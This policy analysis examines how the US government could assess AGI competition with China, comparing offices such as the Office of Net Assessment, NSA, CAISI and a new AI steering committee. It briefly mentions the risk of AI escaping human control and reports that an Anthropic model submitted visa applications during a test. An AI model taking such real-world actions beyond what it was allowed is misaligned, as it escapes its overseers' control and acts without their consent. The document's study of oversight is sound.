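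Competitive framing probably affects governments' decisions more than companies' day-to-day pace. A company will train its next model to keep up with competitors whatever officials call the contest. But officials decide whether companies get public money and priority for supplies, which rules they must follow, and whether to seek an agreement with China. In RAND's AGI exercises, participants' advice on speed and on talks with Beijing depended on whether they worried more about falling behind or about safety.

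RAND could test whether competitive framing encourages racing by simulating the same crisis with two briefings. One group would learn only who was ahead. The other would also get estimates of the risk to both countries and the value of a small lead. If both groups recommended moving equally fast, the framing of an assessment would matter much less than critics fear.

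## The call for technology net assessment

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the government to compare American technology with its rivals' every year. Congress created the commission in 2018, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The Nation accused it of stoking an arms race. The commission's request amounted to technology net assessment, which applies net assessment to rivals' standing and prospects in a technology instead of their armed forces. Would such comparisons help a government deal with AGI, or only rank countries?

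### What the commission asked for

The commission was wary of rankings at first. Its 2019 interim report did not estimate how far China was behind. Vice chairman Robert Work said, "We tried not to have a scorecard," according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*.

Chapter 9 of NSCAI's March 2021 final report, summarised in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, calls for "assessing the relative strengths of the United States and its competitors". NSCAI's blueprint for *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* includes a draft executive order. Section 4(c) of the order calls for an "assessment of the relative competitiveness of U.S. technology sectors", measured against strategic competitors, and an analysis of technology trends. Neither passage uses the words "net assessment", but both call for a comparison of the two sides over time.

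NSCAI had already asked for something similar inside the Pentagon in its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). In 2017 the Pentagon had planned a Strategic Intelligence Analysis Cell to study the enemy's capabilities, American capabilities and technology trends around the world. By 2020 the cell had lost its direct line to the under secretary for research and engineering, and it worked mostly on threatening foreign technologies ("Red" in net assessment terms), neglecting American capabilities ("Blue"). The commission wanted to restore the cell's rank and wider role, with $10 million more for this work and for a scheme to bring in specialists for three to twelve months at a time.

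| | White House request (2021) | Pentagon request (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Technology Competitiveness Council | Strategic Intelligence Analysis Cell |
| Comparison | American technology sectors and those of strategic competitors | Chinese and Russian research, American and allied research, and useful technology available anywhere |
| Data | whatever federal agencies could supply | commercial databases, secret intelligence, and records of American and allied government investment |
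| Readers | the president | senior defence officials and the Pentagon's technologists |
| Timing | once a year | close to real time |

The Pentagon request is the more specific of the two and closer to what Marshall's office did. But it mainly concerned military technology, and that scope is too narrow for AGI.

### The Technology Competitiveness Council

The White House comparison was one of nine parts of a National Technology Strategy that the new council would write. The vice president would chair the council, a new assistant to the president would run it day to day, and the main cabinet secretaries would be members.

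NSCAI argued that no existing White House body could do this job, because each would favour its own concerns. The National Security Council might overemphasise military research and keeping technology secret. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) understood research but had little influence over economic or security policy. The National Economic Council had usually argued for free trade and light regulation. The commission also thought whoever frames the agenda and drafts the options has real power, so it wanted a new official to do both.

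This reasoning makes sense for policymaking but is awkward for an assessment. The same council would compare technologies, recommend export controls and subsidies, and help align agencies' budgets, so it would be reporting on the results of its own advice. The draft order also makes it American policy to keep the lead in critical technologies, so the council could hardly conclude that leading mattered less than something else. Marshall kept assessment separate from recommendations to avoid this kind of pressure.

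The council would also have had a small staff. The commission considered fewer than five people, or fewer than 15 in a stronger version, and expected the smaller version to do its own analysis only "in very limited cases". Other offices would have written most of the comparison, and the council would have assembled it.

### Little about AGI

NSCAI's *The Final Report* does not mention AGI or loss of control in any of its 16 chapter titles or summaries. The closest chapters are Chapter 4, on the strategic risks of autonomous weapons, and Chapter 7, on whether people have good reason to trust AI systems. None of the nine parts of the proposed strategy covers a danger that both countries share.

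The commission did take some shared dangers seriously. It proposed regular talks with China on emerging technology, and a separate dialogue on avoiding escalation that would cover AI-enabled weapons. It also wrote its report before ChatGPT was released. In October 2020 its leaders were impressed by a text generator that could write paragraphs "as if written by a human", so it may be unfair to expect them to have planned for AGI.

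Their successors took up the subject within a few years. *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), says that the country must organise for the arrival of AGI. The paper follows the model of NSC-68, a 1950 document that set out American strategy against the Soviet Union. AGI entered the discussion mainly as a goal to reach before rivals did. The paper's introduction predicts that other nations will try to reach AGI first, and it describes constant attention to the risks of escalation as "counterproductive".

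### Ford's case

In *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy*, Ford and Meyerriecks (2022) make a fuller argument for the method itself. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, and Dawn Meyerriecks, a former CIA deputy director for science and technology, were then at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They argue that Britain and then the United States gained enormous power from the first three industrial revolutions, and that China's leaders want to be first in the fourth.

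Ford and Meyerriecks expect the customers for these assessments to include the Pentagon, the Departments of State, Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, parts of the White House, companies and universities. A good assessment could help officials choose which technologies to fund, prepare for negotiations or notice a threat early. A list of important technologies would not be enough, because officials also need to know whether a country can turn an invention into a product that people use. Ford and Meyerriecks therefore want people with business experience to work alongside the scientists.

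They also want assessors to compare what happened after the government acted with what officials had expected. This would be particularly useful for chip export controls, whose results are still disputed.

In their view, the government is badly equipped for this work, partly because no single office is responsible for it. The intelligence agencies know a lot about adversaries, but the rules generally stop them from analysing American capabilities as a net assessment requires. Policymakers reward the agencies for answering today's questions. The agencies pay little attention to venture capital, company research or technical standards bodies, and many of their analysts can't follow scientific or commercial jargon in a foreign language.

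Ford and Meyerriecks also describe an attitude that "if we haven't stolen it, it can't be that important". They think this is backwards for technology, and that analysts should start with public sources and then use secret collection to fill the gaps. Meyerriecks had held a senior post at the CIA, which gives this criticism some weight.

For AI, their advice works better on China's downloadable models than on American companies' unreleased ones. Learning about the unreleased models would depend more on access to the companies than on better intelligence collection.

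Because few government employees are full-time scientists, Ford and Meyerriecks want to draw heavily on federally funded research and development centres. Outside bodies such as MITRE and RAND run these centres for the government under long-term arrangements. National laboratories, universities and companies would contribute too, and a new support body would help bring in their expertise. MITRE had an interest in the proposal because it would probably have won some of this work. Still, it is hard to see how a small government staff could cover AI, biotechnology and chipmaking without outside help.

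Their first recommendation was that the government try a few assessments on important but manageable subjects, and learn from them before building anything large.

### The 2023 pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF) soon funded a one-year pilot to test a related idea, bringing together scholars from several disciplines. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future* (2023) describes the pilot. The scholars wanted to know where federal research money would do the most good for security, prosperity and people's wellbeing, so comparing countries was only part of the project.

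The network tried to combine computer analysis of patterns in very large datasets, such as collections of scientific papers, with bottom-up analysis by specialists in each field. The best method depended on how mature a technology was, how strong the United States was in it, and how far the policy debate had progressed. The network therefore saw choosing a method as a skill, and wanted programme managers who could match each problem with the right researchers.

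The network found that China had the world's highest share of "disruptive" papers, meaning papers that start a new line of research, and the highest share of papers that led to new fields. People already knew that China published more scientific papers than the United States, but many had assumed that American research was more original.

American and Chinese scientists also wrote more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. The researchers estimated that both countries would produce substantially less scientific knowledge if this cooperation stopped. A ranking would not show this loss, because both countries could end up worse off but in the same order.

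The network called its findings on papers initial measures that experts still needed to check field by field. It found no mature discipline of technology assessment to build on, and it thought the United States lacked the data to track other countries' technology as it developed. The government had also closed or shrunk several programmes that monitored foreign science from offices abroad.

AI was both a subject of the pilot and a tool for it, since large language models made new kinds of comparison possible. But scientific papers are a poor guide to frontier AI, because a company that withholds its best model may also leave the method unpublished, in which case the method would not appear in the data.

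The network recommended a permanent programme that would serve both Congress and the executive branch. Like DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, it would give programme managers short terms and a good deal of freedom. Unlike DARPA, it would not take on high-risk analyses. Avoiding them is a reasonable way for a new office to earn trust, but it could keep the office from studying AGI, because any estimate of when AGI will arrive, or how likely people are to lose control of it, might turn out to be worthless.

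### What happened to the proposals

No president signed the commission's draft order, so the Technology Competitiveness Council was never created. Congress did adopt the idea of a national technology strategy. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 assigned the strategy to OSTP, one of the offices the commission had considered too weak to lead, and made it due every four years instead of every year. The same law required part of the NSF to identify important technologies and national challenges, which led to the pilot.

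In June 2022 Senators Michael Bennet, Ben Sasse and Mark Warner introduced the American Technology Leadership Act, which would have set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis. Bennet and Warner tried again in June 2023 with Todd Young, in the Global Technology Leadership Act. Neither bill became law. The office would have used intelligence and commercial data to compare American strength in critical technologies, including AI, with that of rivals such as China. Making one office responsible for looking at both sides would have addressed Ford and Meyerriecks's main complaint.

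A Pentagon intelligence and analysis office, under the same under secretary as the old cell, took the method further by conceiving and funding *Net Technical Assessment*, a RAND study by Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024). They propose that an assessor describe the state of the art in a technology, measure how countries stand relative to one another, and identify what the technology could do for important military objectives. Scenarios connect a country's technical abilities to those objectives.

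Outside government, the commission's successors made some of these comparisons themselves. SCSP's *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation* (2023) has about thirty pages analyzing the gaps between American and Chinese technology, and a chapter on where in the government a technology strategy could be based. MITRE's *What the Next President Should Do to Maintain Global Tech Leadership* still called for a "trusted entity" to bring the various efforts together. An opinion article in National Security Journal called for an official report on Chinese technology, stating whether the United States or China was ahead in each field.

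The government has paid for methods and experiments but has made no single office responsible for the comparison. A likely reason is that each existing body would lose some influence to a new one, as the commission predicted.

### Does comparing technologies answer the AGI question?

A government deciding whether to slow down or negotiate needs to know how far behind its rival is and how quickly the rival could catch up. A comparison could answer some of these questions. The pilot also suggests that comparisons can correct reassuring but mistaken assumptions.

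A country's lead in AI can stay the same while its strategic situation changes. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones in both 2026 and 2028, but between those years both countries' AI becomes able to replace a research laboratory's staff. An office that reported only the lead would find no change, even though both governments would face faster research, new weapons and perhaps a greater risk of losing control of AI.

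Schmid and colleagues offer a partial remedy, because their method assesses the state of the art before comparing countries. For AGI, the first step should get at least as much effort as the second. It would cover what the best systems, including unreleased ones, can do, how fast they are improving, and how reliably people can correct them.

Analysts should also assess how AI affects other technologies, rather than treat it as one item on a list of ten or twenty. In 2020 NSCAI wrote that AI was speeding up innovation in every field of science and engineering. If that continues, a country's position in biotechnology or materials could soon depend mainly on its AI, and separate rankings of each technology would be slow to show it. It would be better to estimate how much faster each field would move if AI did most of the research, and to identify what would still hold it back. A new drug, for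 example, would still need trials in patients, so a country with good hospitals and quick regulators might gain more than one with a slightly better model.

An assessor needs to ask separate questions about the danger both countries share. The pilot's work on scientific cooperation is a useful model because it estimated what each country would lose if something changed. An assessor could similarly ask what each would lose if an AI system escaped control in either country, and how much sooner they would notice the escape if their companies exchanged warnings.

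None of this would work without information from AI developers. The commission's draft order would require federal agencies to help the council but would require nothing of them. An office with those powers could have compared published papers, patents and released models for years without learning about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026.

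## Where a US government AGI assessment function could sit

Nobody seems to have proposed a US office for AGI net assessment in those words, but several bodies in Washington already do part of the work, and members of Congress want to add another. These bodies differ in what information they are allowed to see, who reads their work, and how easily an official who dislikes a finding can close them.

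### What the job requires

Assessors need secret information about both the United States and China. US intelligence agencies are generally not allowed to analyse American capabilities, and most officials who know those capabilities well don't see the best intelligence on China. For AGI, assessors also need internal data from private companies, whose voluntary reports can leave out an unreleased model.

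They need enough technical skill to judge that data. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which covered one question at one company, took about 27 weeks of staff time. Repeating that every quarter at three companies would keep six or seven people busy all year, not counting work on China, the power grid or the armed forces.

The assessment office also needs a powerful official who wants its assessments. Marshall's main reader was the defence secretary, who could buy a weapon or reorganise a command. AGI policy extends beyond defence to export controls, electricity, rules for companies and talks with Beijing, and only the president can settle disputes among the departments responsible.

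Assessors must be free to report bad news. An office that buys, promotes or regulates AI will find it awkward to write that its own policy is failing. A practical test is what happened the last time a body gave its superiors unwelcome news. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee did so in 1964, and McNamara proposed abolishing it the next day.

The function also has to outlast the people who set it up. Marshall's office took about five years to start issuing its long assessments, which is longer than a presidential term.

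These requirements are hard to meet all at once. A president is more likely to read reports from an assessor who works nearby, but can also fire that assessor more easily. An assessor with legal powers over companies would get more documents, but the people writing them might be less candid.

### The Office of Net Assessment, closed and reopened

ONA is the obvious candidate, since it has practised the method for half a century. CNAS (2025) described it as having about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with anticipating China's military challenge by several decades. But its director's duties came from a Pentagon directive, so a defense secretary could close the office with only a memorandum.

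On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo disestablishing the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* reports that the memo moved the civilian staff to other jobs, sent the officers back to their services and cancelled the office's contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office "consistent with" Hegseth's priorities. On October 24, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget.

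The office had critics in Congress too. Five weeks before the closure, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Hegseth that he feared ONA was not performing its mission and had "engaged in financial waste". He asked about the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and its contracts over the past decade. An office whose main products are secret has trouble answering a charge like this, and an AGI assessment office would too.

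*Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), from the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, seems to contradict the restoration. The list, current as of June 2026, puts Net Assessment in its chapter of former and disestablished positions and doesn't mention the October restoration. The most likely explanation is that the list covers senior posts and the restored office no longer has one. The old director was a principal staff assistant, who advised the secretary directly. The same chapter includes a privacy official whose post Hegseth demoted from that rank on October 16, 2025, so it apparently covers downgraded posts as well as abolished ones.

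The list isn't entirely consistent, since it still counts the Pentagon's chief AI officer among the principal staff assistants, although that officer moved down a level in August 2025. The entry on ONA may also be out of date. Either way, the list is good evidence that the director lost a place near the secretary, but it does little to show that the office is still closed.

To assess AGI, ONA would have a strong claim to see both sides' military secrets. But it has no special right to company data, and it used to buy much of its expertise through contracts like those Hegseth cancelled. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which it has designated a supply chain risk, makes access to companies harder. Anthropic may not want to show the Pentagon its unreleased models, and other companies could reasonably worry about being designated too.

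An office rebuilt to suit a secretary's priorities may also find it harder to question those priorities. In CNAS's view, the old ONA was often contrarian. It is too early to tell whether the new one will be.

### The committee that Congress ordered

The closest thing to an AGI net assessment function in American law is a Pentagon committee. Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025). Congress put a similar committee into the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, and called it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

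According to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, the secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and the committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Its members, according to Lawfare, are senior defence officials who are supposed to forecast how AI will develop, assess where adversaries are heading and plan for systems such as AGI.

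That covers Red, Blue and the technology, so it describes the job well. But the act doesn't define AGI, so the members would have to agree on a definition before they could agree on much else.

The committee also has a conflict of interest. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that it will develop the Pentagon's policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. It would therefore be assessing a competition that its own policies affect.

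The bigger problem is that the committee lacks the time to write an assessment. Its members are senior officials with other full-time jobs, and four meetings a year are only enough to discuss one. The committee would be well placed to use an assessment office's work, but it would be a poor substitute for the office. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly clear whether the committee had met.

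A basis in law gives an office only limited protection. Congress also requires the Pentagon to have an office that oversees tests of major weapons. The law kept that office in existence, but in May 2025 Hegseth cut most of its staff, saying this would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

The same defence act calls for a second group with a narrower task. Under AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, a Pentagon team must assess the department's major AI systems by 2028 and disband by 2030. Its members could teach assessors a lot about how models fail in military use. But the team would learn little about China's models and might disband just as AGI arrived.

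### The Pentagon's AI office

The Pentagon has an office staffed by people who work on AI, but the department has reorganized it repeatedly. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, traces the changes. In 2022, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from 2018. The new office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it to the under secretary for research and engineering.

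It has since become the Super Intelligence Office. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in their reports, websites and job titles. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders. An anonymous source told Vincent that several other senior posts were empty.

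The office's staff shortage is worst where an AGI assessor would most want help. By February 2026, the part of the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon was reporting 378 uses of AI at the time. If the department can't fill ten jobs checking systems it already has, it will probably struggle to hire people who can judge systems that companies haven't released.

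The office's main job is to spread AI through the armed forces, so it would be a bad place to judge whether they are adopting AI too fast. Its new name also creates a terminology problem for every other candidate. If "super intelligence" officially includes routine software, such as a program that sorts invoices, an assessor needs another term for a system that could change the balance of power between countries.

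### The intelligence agencies

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes US intelligence agencies' joint estimates and is established in law. It is good at combining secret reports from many agencies. But it mainly covers foreign countries, so an AGI assessment there would be strong on rivals (Red) and weak on the United States (Blue).

The National Intelligence Council's recent experience with unwelcome estimates is discouraging. In the spring of 2025 it concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted a claim Trump had used to justify deportations. In May Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but analysts elsewhere could easily have concluded that an unwelcome estimate might cost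 them their jobs.

That August, Gabbard announced the end of the council's Strategic Futures Group, which had produced *Global Trends*, a public report on developments up to twenty years ahead. The group would have been the natural place for a long-range study of AGI.

The National Security Agency (NSA) may be better placed. Its AI Security Center has a basis in law, according to Lawfare. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also brought the agency into regular contact with AI companies. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA uses to decide which new models count as frontier models. Participating companies can ask whether a model they are still building is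 likely to qualify.

The NSA could therefore hear about some models before they are finished. It also employs many mathematicians and intercepts foreign communications, and few other agencies have all three advantages. But the scheme is voluntary, and outsiders can't check a secret benchmark.

The NSA also has interests of its own. It both breaks codes and protects American networks, so a model that finds weaknesses in encryption is valuable to one part of its work and dangerous to the other. The agency might judge very well what such a model can do, but less reliably whether companies should build it. Its expertise is also in computers and codes, which leaves out most of what AGI could do to the economy.

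### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump used social media to announce a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He gave the leading role to Jay Clayton, who had become director of national intelligence that summer. This links the task force to the intelligence agencies, though it isn't one of them. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

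The Super Intelligence Force has a more senior customer than any other candidate. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. In this respect it resembles the council that NSCAI recommended in 2021.

Trump didn't specify the force's powers when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). On October 15, the force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the charter gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. The force's leaders asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The leaders did not discuss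 new laws or rules.

Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders have told companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification". That policy had an immediate test case, because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. A well-run reporting system would give assessors some of the data they most lack, especially the time between an incident and its discovery.

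But the force would be a poor permanent home for the assessment function, because its leaders all have other jobs and its 120 days end on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the steering committee's report is due. It would make sense for the two groups to share their work, since Michael is also in charge of the Super Intelligence Office through his Pentagon job.

Trump also set up the force "to ensure that America continues to lead the World". A group with that purpose could report that the United States was falling behind, since this would be a reason to do more. It would be harder for the group to report that the country would be safer with a smaller lead and a slower pace.

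### Commerce, now and under three bills

The Commerce Department already has technical staff who test AI models. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute there in 2023, as part of the government's standards agency, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Neither step required legislation. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. They may find it easier to work with because it can't fine them.

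CAISI has published something close to a small technology net assessment. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, with American ones and found the Chinese models behind on performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as proof of American dominance. The finding may well have been right, but CAISI's staff would have been in a harder position if the Chinese models had won. The comparison also covered only released models.

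Three proposals in Congress would go much further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator at the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
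- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act would help an assessor the most, because its embedded evaluators could see unreleased models. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace a company's researchers before then, in 2027.

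A regulator would also make an awkward assessor, because after approving a model, its officials would have a reason to keep believing the model was safe. Commerce also runs the chip export controls, so if it wrote the full assessment, it would have to judge whether its own policy was working. The regulator would do better to collect the data and pass its findings to a separate assessor.

### The White House

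Marshall began at the NSC, and there is still a case for putting an assessor there. The staff can ask any department for papers, and the national security adviser sees the president daily. The NSC is also the most natural audience for an assessment that spans chips, power, diplomacy and war.

But crises pull the NSC staff away from less urgent work, and Marshall struggled to start even a first study there. Presidents also reorganise the staff as they please. The Trump administration cut it sharply in May 2025, and a long-range group with no part in immediate decisions would have been an easy target.

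### Congress's own agencies

GAO is better at reporting bad news than the other options. In October 2026 it told Congress that the Pentagon's AI office had workforce and collaboration problems, and nobody at GAO seems to have suffered for it. The agency works for Congress, and its head serves a single fifteen-year term, long enough to outlast several presidents.

GAO is slow, though. It took about two years to complete that study, which a Senate committee requested in 2024. GAO also can't make anyone act. In the same report, it suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out its earlier AI recommendations.

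The Congressional Research Service is quicker but does a different job. Its *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) is typical: it explains a law to members of Congress and points out issues they might want to consider. The agency mostly uses public sources, which would be a serious handicap in assessing AGI.

Congress founded its own agency for studying new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and closed it in 1995 by ending its funding. It never repealed the law that created the office, so the office could legally reopen if Congress funded it again. As with the weapons-testing office, having a legal basis does not guarantee the capacity to do much work.

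None of these agencies has the president as a customer. They would be more useful for checking an executive-branch assessment, for example by comparing its past predictions with what happened.

### RAND and similar centres

RAND already has many of the people an AGI assessment function would need. It runs the AGI crisis exercises, it developed a method of technology net assessment for the Pentagon, and some of its staff have security clearances. It can also pay more than the civil service and hire a specialist for a year.

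But a research centre sees only the secrets its sponsor chooses to show it, as the bomber analysts found in the 1950s. It also needs the sponsor to keep paying. When Hegseth closed ONA, he ended its outside contracts on the same day. Philanthropists concerned about AI risk have paid for some of RAND's AI research. This makes RAND less dependent on the Pentagon, but it also lets opponents dismiss a worrying finding as what the donors wanted.

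METR has probably seen more of one AI company's internal research than any government assessor has. It got that access by agreement with Anthropic, and a company that disliked the results could refuse the next time.

### What Britain did

Britain's Ministry of Defence opened a net assessment office in 2022 and now calls it the Office for Net Assessment and Challenge. "Challenge" means testing the ministry's own plans, for instance with war games and teams who argue against them. Including disagreement in the office's job description is a simple way to protect it, because a minister who complains about being contradicted is objecting to work the office was assigned.

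It may not be enough. In 2024 the historian Rob Johnson, who had by then left his post as the office's first director, told the Financial Times that British forces were unprepared for a conflict of any scale. His remarks don't show how bluntly he had put this to ministers, or whether they listened.

Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science ministry and tests leading models, including American ones, by agreement with their developers. So the people who compare rivals over the long term and the people who understand frontier AI work in different ministries. Neither institution has publicly taken on a full net assessment of AGI. The United States divides the work in roughly the same way between ONA and CAISI, and leaves roughly the same gap.

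### A new office or an old one?

Ford and Meyerriecks make the broadest argument for a dedicated function, which is that no single office is responsible for the comparison. The Office of Global Competition Analysis that senators proposed would have filled that gap. CNAS argued in defence of ONA that a small group with no programmes to protect can risk being contrarian, and that a dozen people cost almost nothing by Pentagon standards. The same argument applies to a new function.

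None of them was writing mainly about AGI, which makes the case stronger in one way. An existing department will tend to see AGI as a version of its usual business. The Pentagon will see a weapon, the NSA a threat to networks, and Commerce a product to test or sell. An office that only assessed AGI would have less reason to leave out whatever didn't fit an existing mission.

Rounds and the members of Congress who wrote the steering committee into law would adapt an existing body, since they gave the task to officials who already had posts. NSCAI took the same approach in its 2020 request about the Pentagon's analysis cell. An existing office already has secure rooms, cleared staff and a budget line. Grassley's complaints also suggest caution about new offices, because a small secret one can go for years without showing anyone what it produces.

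The choice depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. If it is twenty years away, as the expert panel's median forecast implies, a dedicated civilian office is worth the wait. There would be time for Congress to take two years to pass the law and for the staff to take five more to learn the job. If AGI might arrive by 2030, the office would hardly have finished its first long assessment by then.

Nobody knows which of these options is right, so it would be sensible to start within an existing office, ONA, and ask Congress to make the function permanent later. ONA could have a team of perhaps twenty people working only on AGI, some of them on loan from the NSA and CAISI. Twenty is a guess, but six or seven people could cover the American companies, leaving about a dozen for China and everything else.

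CAISI would be a better choice than the Pentagon for dealing with those companies. It could pass on its conclusions and keep the raw data, under a written rule that the Pentagon may not use any of the information in contract disputes. That might reassure a company in Anthropic's position, though probably not completely. If one of the three bills passed, the new regulator could take over this role.

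The team should send each assessment to the defence secretary and the national security adviser on the same day, so that neither could suppress it alone. Congress could require a classified copy for its intelligence committees and a short annual public summary, whose absence would at least be noticeable.

An assessment written in the Pentagon is likely to treat AGI as a military contest with China, and some critics already think comparing the two countries encourages them to race. The team would need standing instructions to report the risk both countries share as well as their relative positions. Three agencies would also have to cooperate for years, which they might not do without pressure from the White House. A single new office would avoid the need for this cooperation, if it could open in time.

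The ratings in this table are rough judgments of each body as it stood in early December 2026. The row for the Commerce regulator assumes that Congress passes something like the SAFE AI Act.

| Candidate | Both sides' secrets | Company data | Technical skill | Senior customer | Free to report bad news | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment | good | poor | fair | fair, since its downgrade | uncertain | poor: closed once already |
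| AI Futures Steering Committee | good | poor | fair | good | fair | fair: in law, but with no public sign of activity |
| Super Intelligence Office | fair | fair | fair | fair | poor | fair: often reorganised |
| National Intelligence Council | fair: mostly foreign | poor | fair | good | poor | fair |
| National Security Agency | good | fair: voluntary | good, mainly in cybersecurity | good | uncertain | good |
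| Super Intelligence Force | good | fair: reporting system planned | fair | very good | poor | poor: 120-day task |
| CAISI | poor | fair: voluntary | good | fair | uncertain | fair |
| Commerce regulator (proposed) | poor | very good | good, if it can hire | fair | fair | good, once in law |
| National Security Council staff | good | poor | poor | very good | poor | poor |
| Government Accountability Office | fair | poor | fair | fair: Congress only | very good | very good |
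| RAND and similar centres | fair: depends on the sponsor | fair: by agreement | good | fair | fair | fair: depends on contracts |
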